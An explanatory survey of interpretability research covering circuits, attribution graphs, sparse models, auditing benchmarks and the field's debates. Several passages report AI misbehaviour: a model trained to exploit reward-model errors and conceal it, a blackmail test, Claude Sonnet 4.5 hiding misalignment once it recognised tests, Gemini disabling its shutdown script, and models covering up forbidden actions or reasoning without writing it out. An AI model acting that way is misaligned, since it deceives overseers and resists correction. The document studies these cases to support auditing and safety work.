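*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. This task is called indirect object identification, and researchers still use it as a test bed. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name ranks above every other token.

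Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a part's effect on one chosen target and leaves its other effects alone. They first looked for heads that directly raise the score of "Mary", then for heads that influence those, and so on. They arrived at 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Three classes do the main work:

- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
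- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) bring this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of the next group away from "John".
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two of the smaller classes help detect the duplicate name. A third lowers the right name's score, possibly to hedge against confident mistakes, and the fourth backs up the name movers. To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

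They then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, leaving the MLP blocks in place. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct answer's score, came within 0.1 of the full model. It was a less complete account, but omitting heads that lower the score can offset the effect of omitting heads that raise it.

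A stricter test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. They did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks, which is consistent with the failures on romantic sentences that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found later.

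The account did better at predicting behaviour on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account had not covered.

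### Attribution graphs

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, and an account built from heads leaves the MLP blocks largely unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trace the model's computation through transcoder features, one prompt at a time. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP block at that layer and every later layer. Replacing every MLP block with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on about 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

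To match the original model's output more closely on a particular prompt, they add back the transcoder's error at every layer and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches exactly, but only because the added errors contain everything the features fail to explain. The connections between features are now linear, so the strength of each one is the activation of the source feature times a weight that is fixed for that prompt. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a second feature contributes 1.2 to the second feature's input. An attribution graph plots these connections between the features, input tokens, errors and outputs. Pruning the less influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

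*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", alongside a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the pair Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to give that answer.

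Other interventions gave less clear results. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two kinds of path seem to be separate, but the graph did not predict the exact answer.

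Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. "Satisfying" has no independent definition, so the figure is a rough guide to how often a skilled team will learn something from a graph.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically and found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones. Some agreement is also automatic,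 because the intervention method holds part of the network fixed and guarantees the predicted effects there. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's actual output the best evidence.

The largest gap is that the method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In the circuit for indirect objects, the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention, so an attribution graph would leave out the step that determines the choice between Mary and John. Anyone can look for such gaps in open models with *circuit-tracer*, a free software package that builds the graphs and runs the interventions.

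### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models to have circuits that are easier to find. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to 0, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places. They trained the models to predict Python code and examined them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers.

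For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could keep the loss below a target while every other part stayed at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only a circuit from the model badly damaged performance on its task.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's main parts have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly trace the circuit without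 knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to wrongly close only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the complete model. They also made the model wrongly close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

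These predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because they concern unfamiliar inputs and follow from a specific detail of the mechanism. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so they may use the same averaging mechanism, although a shared failure doesn't prove it.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Circuits for more complex tasks still spread concepts over several nodes. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The main obstacle is the computing power required. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of the same capability, so they do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier.

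They therefore tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges", trained maps that translate activations between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model made it much more likely to produce the other mark. A second such experiment had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not the case in dense models.

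### Scores that depend on the experiment

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87% score for the indirect object circuit depends heavily on how one measures it. They varied whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, whether to replace activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and whether to treat token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. Seven earlier studies of various behaviours had used seven different methods, so their scores are not comparable.

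The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which in this example hides how poorly the circuit matches the model on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between prompts in the real circuit too, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

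The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to 0 removes the position information. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under the second test but not the first. An earlier study had searched for circuits with the first method and graded them against an answer based on the second, which made the search algorithms look worse than they were. When Miller and colleagues used the same method for both, and applied it to connections, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly.

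They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that behavior, so the circuit doesn't need to account for it. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only when reported with the prompts, the replacement value, the parts ablated and the metric.

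### Parts that compensate

Wang and colleagues were surprised that removing all the name mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads, which had not performed this function before, took over. The researchers suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

When backup parts compensate for an ablated part, they make it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost effect. At that rate, a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would seem to add only 0.6 when ablated. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing.

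Path patching avoids some of this problem because it can change what a head sends directly to the output without changing what later heads do. Removing groups of parts together also helps. So does denoising, which can reveal either of two parts that can substitute for each other. However, the number of possible groups doubles with every added part, so nobody can test them all in a large model.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

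In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all their test data with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations, or ways to assign logical operations to its neurons that fitted the activations. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

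One circuit can have several interpretations, depending on which activations count as "true" and which as "false". A neuron that computes x1 + x2 for binary inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as true, and AND if only 2 does.

Several circuits can fit because networks contain redundant parts. For inputs of 0 and 1, both networks for |x1 − x2| in this report compute XOR. Suppose a larger network adds their outputs and answers "different" if the total exceeds 0.5. The total is 0 or 2, or 0 or 1 with either half removed, so the answer is right in both cases. Each half is a perfect circuit by this test, but the halves work differently and the network uses both. The stricter test of Wang and colleagues would reveal the problem, because removing one half from the full network leaves the behaviour intact.

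Better tests would therefore eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but not necessarily the competing interpretations. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity in these experiments either. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 interpreted circuits with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, which gives some hope for language models because they learn many tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the problem disappears at scale.

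They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour and allows people to control it. That is enough for someone who wants to fix a known error, but not for an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden mechanism, because finding one circuit that produces a behaviour doesn't show that no other exists.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

To look for a known algorithm in a network, a researcher writes down the algorithm with intermediate variables, such as "which name is repeated", and trains a map between these variables and the network's activations. The researcher then swaps a variable's value for the one it would have on another input, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two agree.

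Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task, provided the map between them is unrestricted and four other conditions hold. The set of inputs must be countable, every layer must give each input a different activation, every answer must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Text models plausibly come close to meeting these conditions.

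If a layer gives each input a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Such maps can sometimes be learned from limited data, which their existence alone does not guarantee. Sutter and colleagues trained them on language models with random weights, which cannot identify indirect objects, and reached 100% accuracy on new examples. On a different task, one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every type of map, probably because the maps were too small.

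The usual defence is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but cannot act as a lookup table. In the experiments on indirect objects, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task, so the restriction makes the test informative. But it assumes that the network represents the variables linearly, and there is good evidence that some features are not linear. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. The random-network control for sparse autoencoders is also useful here. The same kind of map should score clearly lower on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

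### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

With so many choices open to researchers, a new method can easily look better than an old one because its authors tested it differently. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods under the same conditions, on four tasks and five models. It has two tracks:

- **Circuit localization** tests how well a method finds the parts and connections that matter for a task. A method submits circuits of different sizes, or a ranking of parts, and its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. This rewards methods that keep most of the behaviour with few parts.
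- **Causal variable localization** tests how well a method finds where a model represents a given intermediate variable. The benchmark changes the variable at the proposed place and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

In the first results, attribution and mask optimization were the best methods for finding circuits. Attribution uses derivatives to estimate the effects of many patches at once, while mask optimization learns which parts to remove, much as in the work of Gao and colleagues. The best method for finding variables was distributed alignment search, which trains a linear map of the kind described above. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. The comparison somewhat favours distributed alignment search, because it learns from examples of the variable it has to find, while an autoencoder learns its features without information about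 the task.

A competition later in 2025 improved results on both tracks. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable both worked particularly well for finding circuits. On the other track, the substantial gains came from non-linear methods. These may have found variables that linear maps miss, but the proof by Sutter and colleagues suggests that the more flexible maps may have computed more of the variables themselves instead of finding them in the model. Scoring the same methods on randomly initialised models would help distinguish these explanations.

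## Accuracy when the right answer is known

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives every method a variable to look for. An auditor seldom has one. She may not know whether a model has a hidden flaw, and if she finds signs of one, she has no known answer to check them against. Researchers create tests with known answers by training a particular behaviour into a model or collecting text that people have labelled. They then check whether a method recovers the behaviour or the labels.

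The fairest way to test an interpretability method is on questions with known answers, because a plausible wrong answer gets no credit. Descriptions of activations can do well on other measures and still be false, as with the natural language autoencoder (NLA) whose training started from false statements. Known answers also let researchers compare the method with simpler ones, such as questioning the model or searching its training data. If those do as well, the interpretability tool isn't needed for that task.

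### Planting an answer

Researchers call a model altered for such a test a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. They choose a behaviour, train the model until it shows that behaviour, and confirm the result by experiment. Without that confirmation, a failure to find the behaviour might only mean that the model doesn't have it. Investigators who haven't been told what the behaviour is then examine the model, and someone who knows grades their reports.

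A complete test would also include unaltered models, to measure false alarms. Suppose a method flags 90% of the models that have a hidden objective and 10% of those that don't. If 2 models in 100 have one, it will flag about 2 correctly and 10 wrongly. Neither the 2025 auditing game nor the NLA benchmark that grew out of it included an unaltered model, so they measure how often investigators identify a real flaw but not how often they would report one in a sound model.

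Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because their designers can describe them in a sentence and train them in with a concentrated set of examples. Behaviour that arises in ordinary training may come from millions of examples that each contribute a little, and it may have no existing name. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind think constructed model organisms are so artificial that researchers can easily study quirks that won't generalise. They still regard recovering a planted goal as a good test of whether researchers understand a model. If planted flaws are easier to find, failing to find them is strong evidence against a method, but finding them is only moderate evidence in its favour.

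### The auditing game of 2025

In Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*, a red team trained a model with a secret objective, and four blue teams had to discover it. The blue teams did not know how the red team had trained the model, and they had different levels of access to the model and its data. The red team graded their reports.

The secret objective concerned reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The chatbot learned to do whatever reward models overrate, whether or not users would want it. The red team first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make. Some were harmless, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, but others could do harm, such as underrating advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the chatbot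 to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

To check what the model had learned, the red team never rewarded it for exploiting five of the errors it had read about. The model exploited these five anyway, along with new errors that the researchers introduced later. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this behavior, so there was a general objective for the blue teams to find.

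The three teams with access to the training data found the model's hidden objective, and the fourth team did not. The successful teams could combine several techniques, including data analysis, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and behavioural tests, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. With only four teams and one model, the result is closer to a case study than to a measured success rate.

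*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that the game is hard to repeat with people, because human auditors know the answer after playing once, their skill varies, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. It proposes having language models conduct the audit, since an agent can start afresh any number of times. In experiments of this kind, Bricken and colleagues found that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the misaligned model but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a search engine for those documents.

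### Natural language autoencoders as auditing tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their benchmark to avoid this problem. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text with none of the invented documents. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. In different runs, they gave the auditor different combinations of tools for talking to the target, searching its training data and inspecting its activations.

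To win, an agent's report had to show that the target was exploiting errors it had learned about as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe and got one containing chocolate. It then ran the NLA on the answer and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with the NLA found the cause in 12% of runs without access to training data. Agents that could only talk to the model or use an SAE essentially never did. If runs with the NLA are independent, ten of them have a 72% chance of finding the cause at least once, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer would still have to work out which of the ten reports to trust.

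When agents could search all of the training data, the NLA raised their win rate. When they could search only the pretraining corpus, which contained the invented documents, plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents did better with only this corpus than with all the data. They tended to assume that the flaw came from later training, so they searched that data first when they had it. Without it, they soon searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

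The SAE did not reliably help in any combination of tools. It had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The NLA mostly helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

Some features of the benchmark probably favour the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA two thirds of the way through, where they had placed their other Claude NLAs, mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rubric to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the earlier rubric undervalued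 it. They checked the new rubric against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, but the change still favours tools that read a model's internals.

The NLA also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained traces of the invented documents. When it mentioned reward-model bias, it may have been drawing partly on those weights as well as on the activation it was describing. This makes the benchmark a weaker test of how accurately an NLA reads activations, though an auditor may not care, since either source reveals the objective. Running the same NLA on activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two sources.

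Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contained a known answer by accident. It used a safety test in which the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, to see whether it will resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and found signs of this suspicion less often than the model stated it. Random sampling can easily miss the written remark, which takes up only a small part of a response of several thousand tokens. However, the descriptions of tokens right beside the remark did not mention the suspicion either. An auditor who finds no suspicion in a set of NLA descriptions therefore can't conclude that the model has none.

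### Neurons as detectors and as clues to finetuning

Analyzing single neurons requires no second network. In the first of two posts, Shone and Dunlap argued that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers believed. In the second, from November 2026, they tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open-weight models.

The first task was detecting harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readouts, without any labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

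This ranking makes sense because a keyword filter misses a dangerous request that avoids the listed words, while a neuron can respond to the subject of the request. A trained classifier does better still because it has seen examples of exactly what it should find. Neurons are therefore most useful against a new kind of misuse, for which nobody has yet collected examples.

Shone and Dunlap also tested steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream during a run to change the model's behaviour. They used the vectors that neurons already add to the stream, and these steered about as well as trained methods.

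For auditing, they compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. Their model organisms covered three kinds of planted behaviour:

- **A backdoor** makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code.
- **Subliminal learning** passes a trait from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait.

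The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap developed methods that detect them from the weights. They also report that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so descriptions written for the original model may still be useful for the finetuned one. But the comparison requires both versions of the model, which the developer has but outsiders usually lack unless the developer has published both. It is also less suited to finding flaws that arose during pretraining, since the earlier version would already contain them.

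Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to make them "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, using a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. Such a model can do badly on a benchmark of hazardous questions and still contain the answers, so examining its neurons provides information that the benchmark score alone does not.

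### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been compared with simple methods most thoroughly, and they have often performed worse. For detection, the usual comparison is with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and reports a detection when the sum passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. The SAE-based alternative is a classifier that may use only a few entries of the SAE's learned dictionary.

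Nanda and colleagues expected probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. An ordinary probe can exploit any pattern that happens to separate the training examples, while a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have to use the concept itself. This prediction was mostly wrong. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Absorption, which leaves general features with hidden exceptions, may be part of the reason. Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving SAEs lower priority.

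Anthropic had reached a milder version of the same conclusion in 2024 with classifiers for text about biological weapons. SAE features helped in a few situations but added a lot of complexity. Raw activations were a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice where performance matters most.

The 2025 benchmark AxBench extended the comparison to steering. It tests whether a method can make a model's answers express a given concept and whether the method can detect that concept in text. Prompting, which means asking the model in words, steered better than any of the methods that alter activations. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

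*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (2026) is a response to AxBench. The two findings are compatible, because AxBench tested particular dictionaries with a particular way of choosing features, and a better choice of dictionary, feature or steering strength could reverse the ranking. A practitioner needs to know whether the baseline was tuned as much as the SAE, and whether the SAE still outperforms it on concepts that weren't used in the tuning.

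Probes, like distributed alignment search, have an advantage over SAEs because they learn from labelled examples. Nanda and colleagues conclude that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that a researcher who already has a question does better to build a dataset for it. They credit SAEs with extracting a hidden goal, among other discoveries. That example is less convincing in light of the NLA benchmark, where an SAE trained on generic data did not help agents find the same kind of goal.

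### The dispute over the record

Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". Part of their argument is theoretical. They point out that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. Any explanation short enough to grasp must therefore leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases, where risks often arise. They compare the field to trying to forecast the weather by tracking single molecules.

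Hendrycks and Hiscott also draw on the field's history to argue for putting less money into mechanistic work and more into representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but the components they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

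The argument about length is strong against explaining a whole model but weaker against narrower aims. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model exploits its reward model needs only one fact, which fits in a sentence. Representation engineering also works on a model's activations, so the disagreement is about the level at which to study them, not whether to look inside the model.

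Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to doubts of this kind without naming these critics. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists have not given up on those. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people design the training procedure but do not choose the weights. Still, researchers can measure and change any part of a network as often as they like, which no biologist can do with an animal. Potts also lists improvements to models that came from studying their internals, including better architectures inspired by induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns.

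Potts largely agreed with the critics about safety, writing that he could not point to a success story for interpretability there. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed circuits or neurons to find or fix the problem. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

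When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Nanda and colleagues recount that when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction may have changed other things too, so the true rate in ordinary use could differ, but the 0% was clearly misleading. SAEs did not improve on this simple steering vector.

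Google DeepMind's team used this case in December 2025 to explain its turn to "pragmatic" interpretability. Nanda and colleagues give these reasons for the change:

- Models have become far more capable, so researchers can now study safety questions that used to be out of reach.
- Ambitious reverse-engineering, their own included, had made disappointing progress.
- Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters most today, which involves large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning.

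The team now chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal, and tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they reworded the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

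A commenter on the post by Nanda and colleagues objected that this approach would rule out real breakthroughs, since Newton could not have said in advance what his work would be good for. Nanda and colleagues concede that the objection may be right and want part of the field to continue open-ended research. They expect such work to attract more than its fair share of researchers anyway, because researchers enjoy it. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda sees the original hope of deeply understanding what AI systems think as "probably dead".

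A year later, Anthropic's team made a similar change for different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research into model cognition and generalisation. He says the change is needed because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

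Lindsey also expects models to become harder to monitor by reading what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the reasoning, a simple baseline, was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025, but it will explain less if models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Methods that did worse than this baseline in 2025 could do better than it on newer models, so the comparisons need repeating as models change.

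| Method | Task | Baseline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams with training data, SAEs and behavioural tests | Find a planted objective | A team without training data | Three teams with data succeeded; the team without it failed | Anthropic |
| NLA, no training data | Find the cause of planted behaviour | Conversation alone, or with an SAE | 12% of runs, against almost none | The Decoder |
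| NLA with the pretraining corpus | The same | Text search alone | No benefit | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| SAE trained on generic text | The same | The same tools without the SAE | No reliable benefit | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Neurons chosen without labels | Detect harmful text | Keyword and similarity search; trained classifiers | Generally better than search, usually worse than classifiers | Shone and Dunlap |
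| Neurons' output vectors | Steer behaviour | Trained steering methods | About equal | Shone and Dunlap |
| SAE features | Detect harmful intent | A simple baseline | Worse | Hendrycks and Hiscott |
| SAE features | Steer towards a concept | Prompting and other simple methods | Worse in 2025; a 2026 reply reports that SAEs can win | AxBench and the reply to it |
| SAE features | Suppress awareness of being tested | A steering vector | No better | Nanda and colleagues |

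## Writing a formal specification for a network

Every success rate in the previous section comes from a sample of cases. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it establishes only the property that someone has specified. Mistakes in choosing that property are easy to miss because a verifier can also prove a badly chosen one.

A specification consists of a set X of covered inputs and a property P that the outputs must have. For a network f, the formula is

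for all x in X, P(f(x)).

For the example network y = |x1 − x2|, X contains all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and P(y) might be y ≤ 1.

### The main kinds

| Kind | Formula | What a proof reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | For all x in X, a ≤ f(x) ≤ b | The output stays within these limits on X |
| Local robustness | For all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x) | No small change to this one input x changes the answer, which may still be wrong |
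| Monotonicity | For all x and x′ that differ only in feature i, with xi ≤ x′i, f(x) ≤ f(x′) | Raising feature i never lowers the output |
| Fairness | For all x and x′ that differ only in feature i, f(x) = f(x′) | Feature i has no effect while the other features stay fixed |
| Equivalence | For all x in X, f(x) and g(x) differ by at most δ | Network g can replace network f on X, within this tolerance |

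The last three compare two runs, so a verifier has to deal with two inputs or two networks at once.

The example network is robust in the sense that changing each input by at most 0.05 changes the output by at most 0.1. It is not monotone in x1, because raising x1 from 0.2 to 0.5 while x2 stays at 0.9 lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4. Bollig adds permutation invariance, meaning that reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged. The example network also has this property, since |x1 − x2| = |x2 − x1|.

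Monotonicity and fairness come closest to an explanation, because they describe how one input affects the output. But all these properties concern only the function from inputs to outputs, so the two-neuron and three-neuron networks for |x1 − x2| satisfy the same ones.

### A property of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own (both in radians), and the two speeds in feet per second. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The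 system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (2017), the paper on an early verifier of that name, lists ten properties of these networks. Property 3 requires that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

| Part of the sentence | Inequality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder is directly ahead | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 | Within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
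| It is moving towards the aircraft | ψ ≥ 3.10 | Within about 2.4 degrees of head-on, which is π |
| (no counterpart) | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 | Between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away |
| (no counterpart) | Own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960 | Both aircraft are fast |
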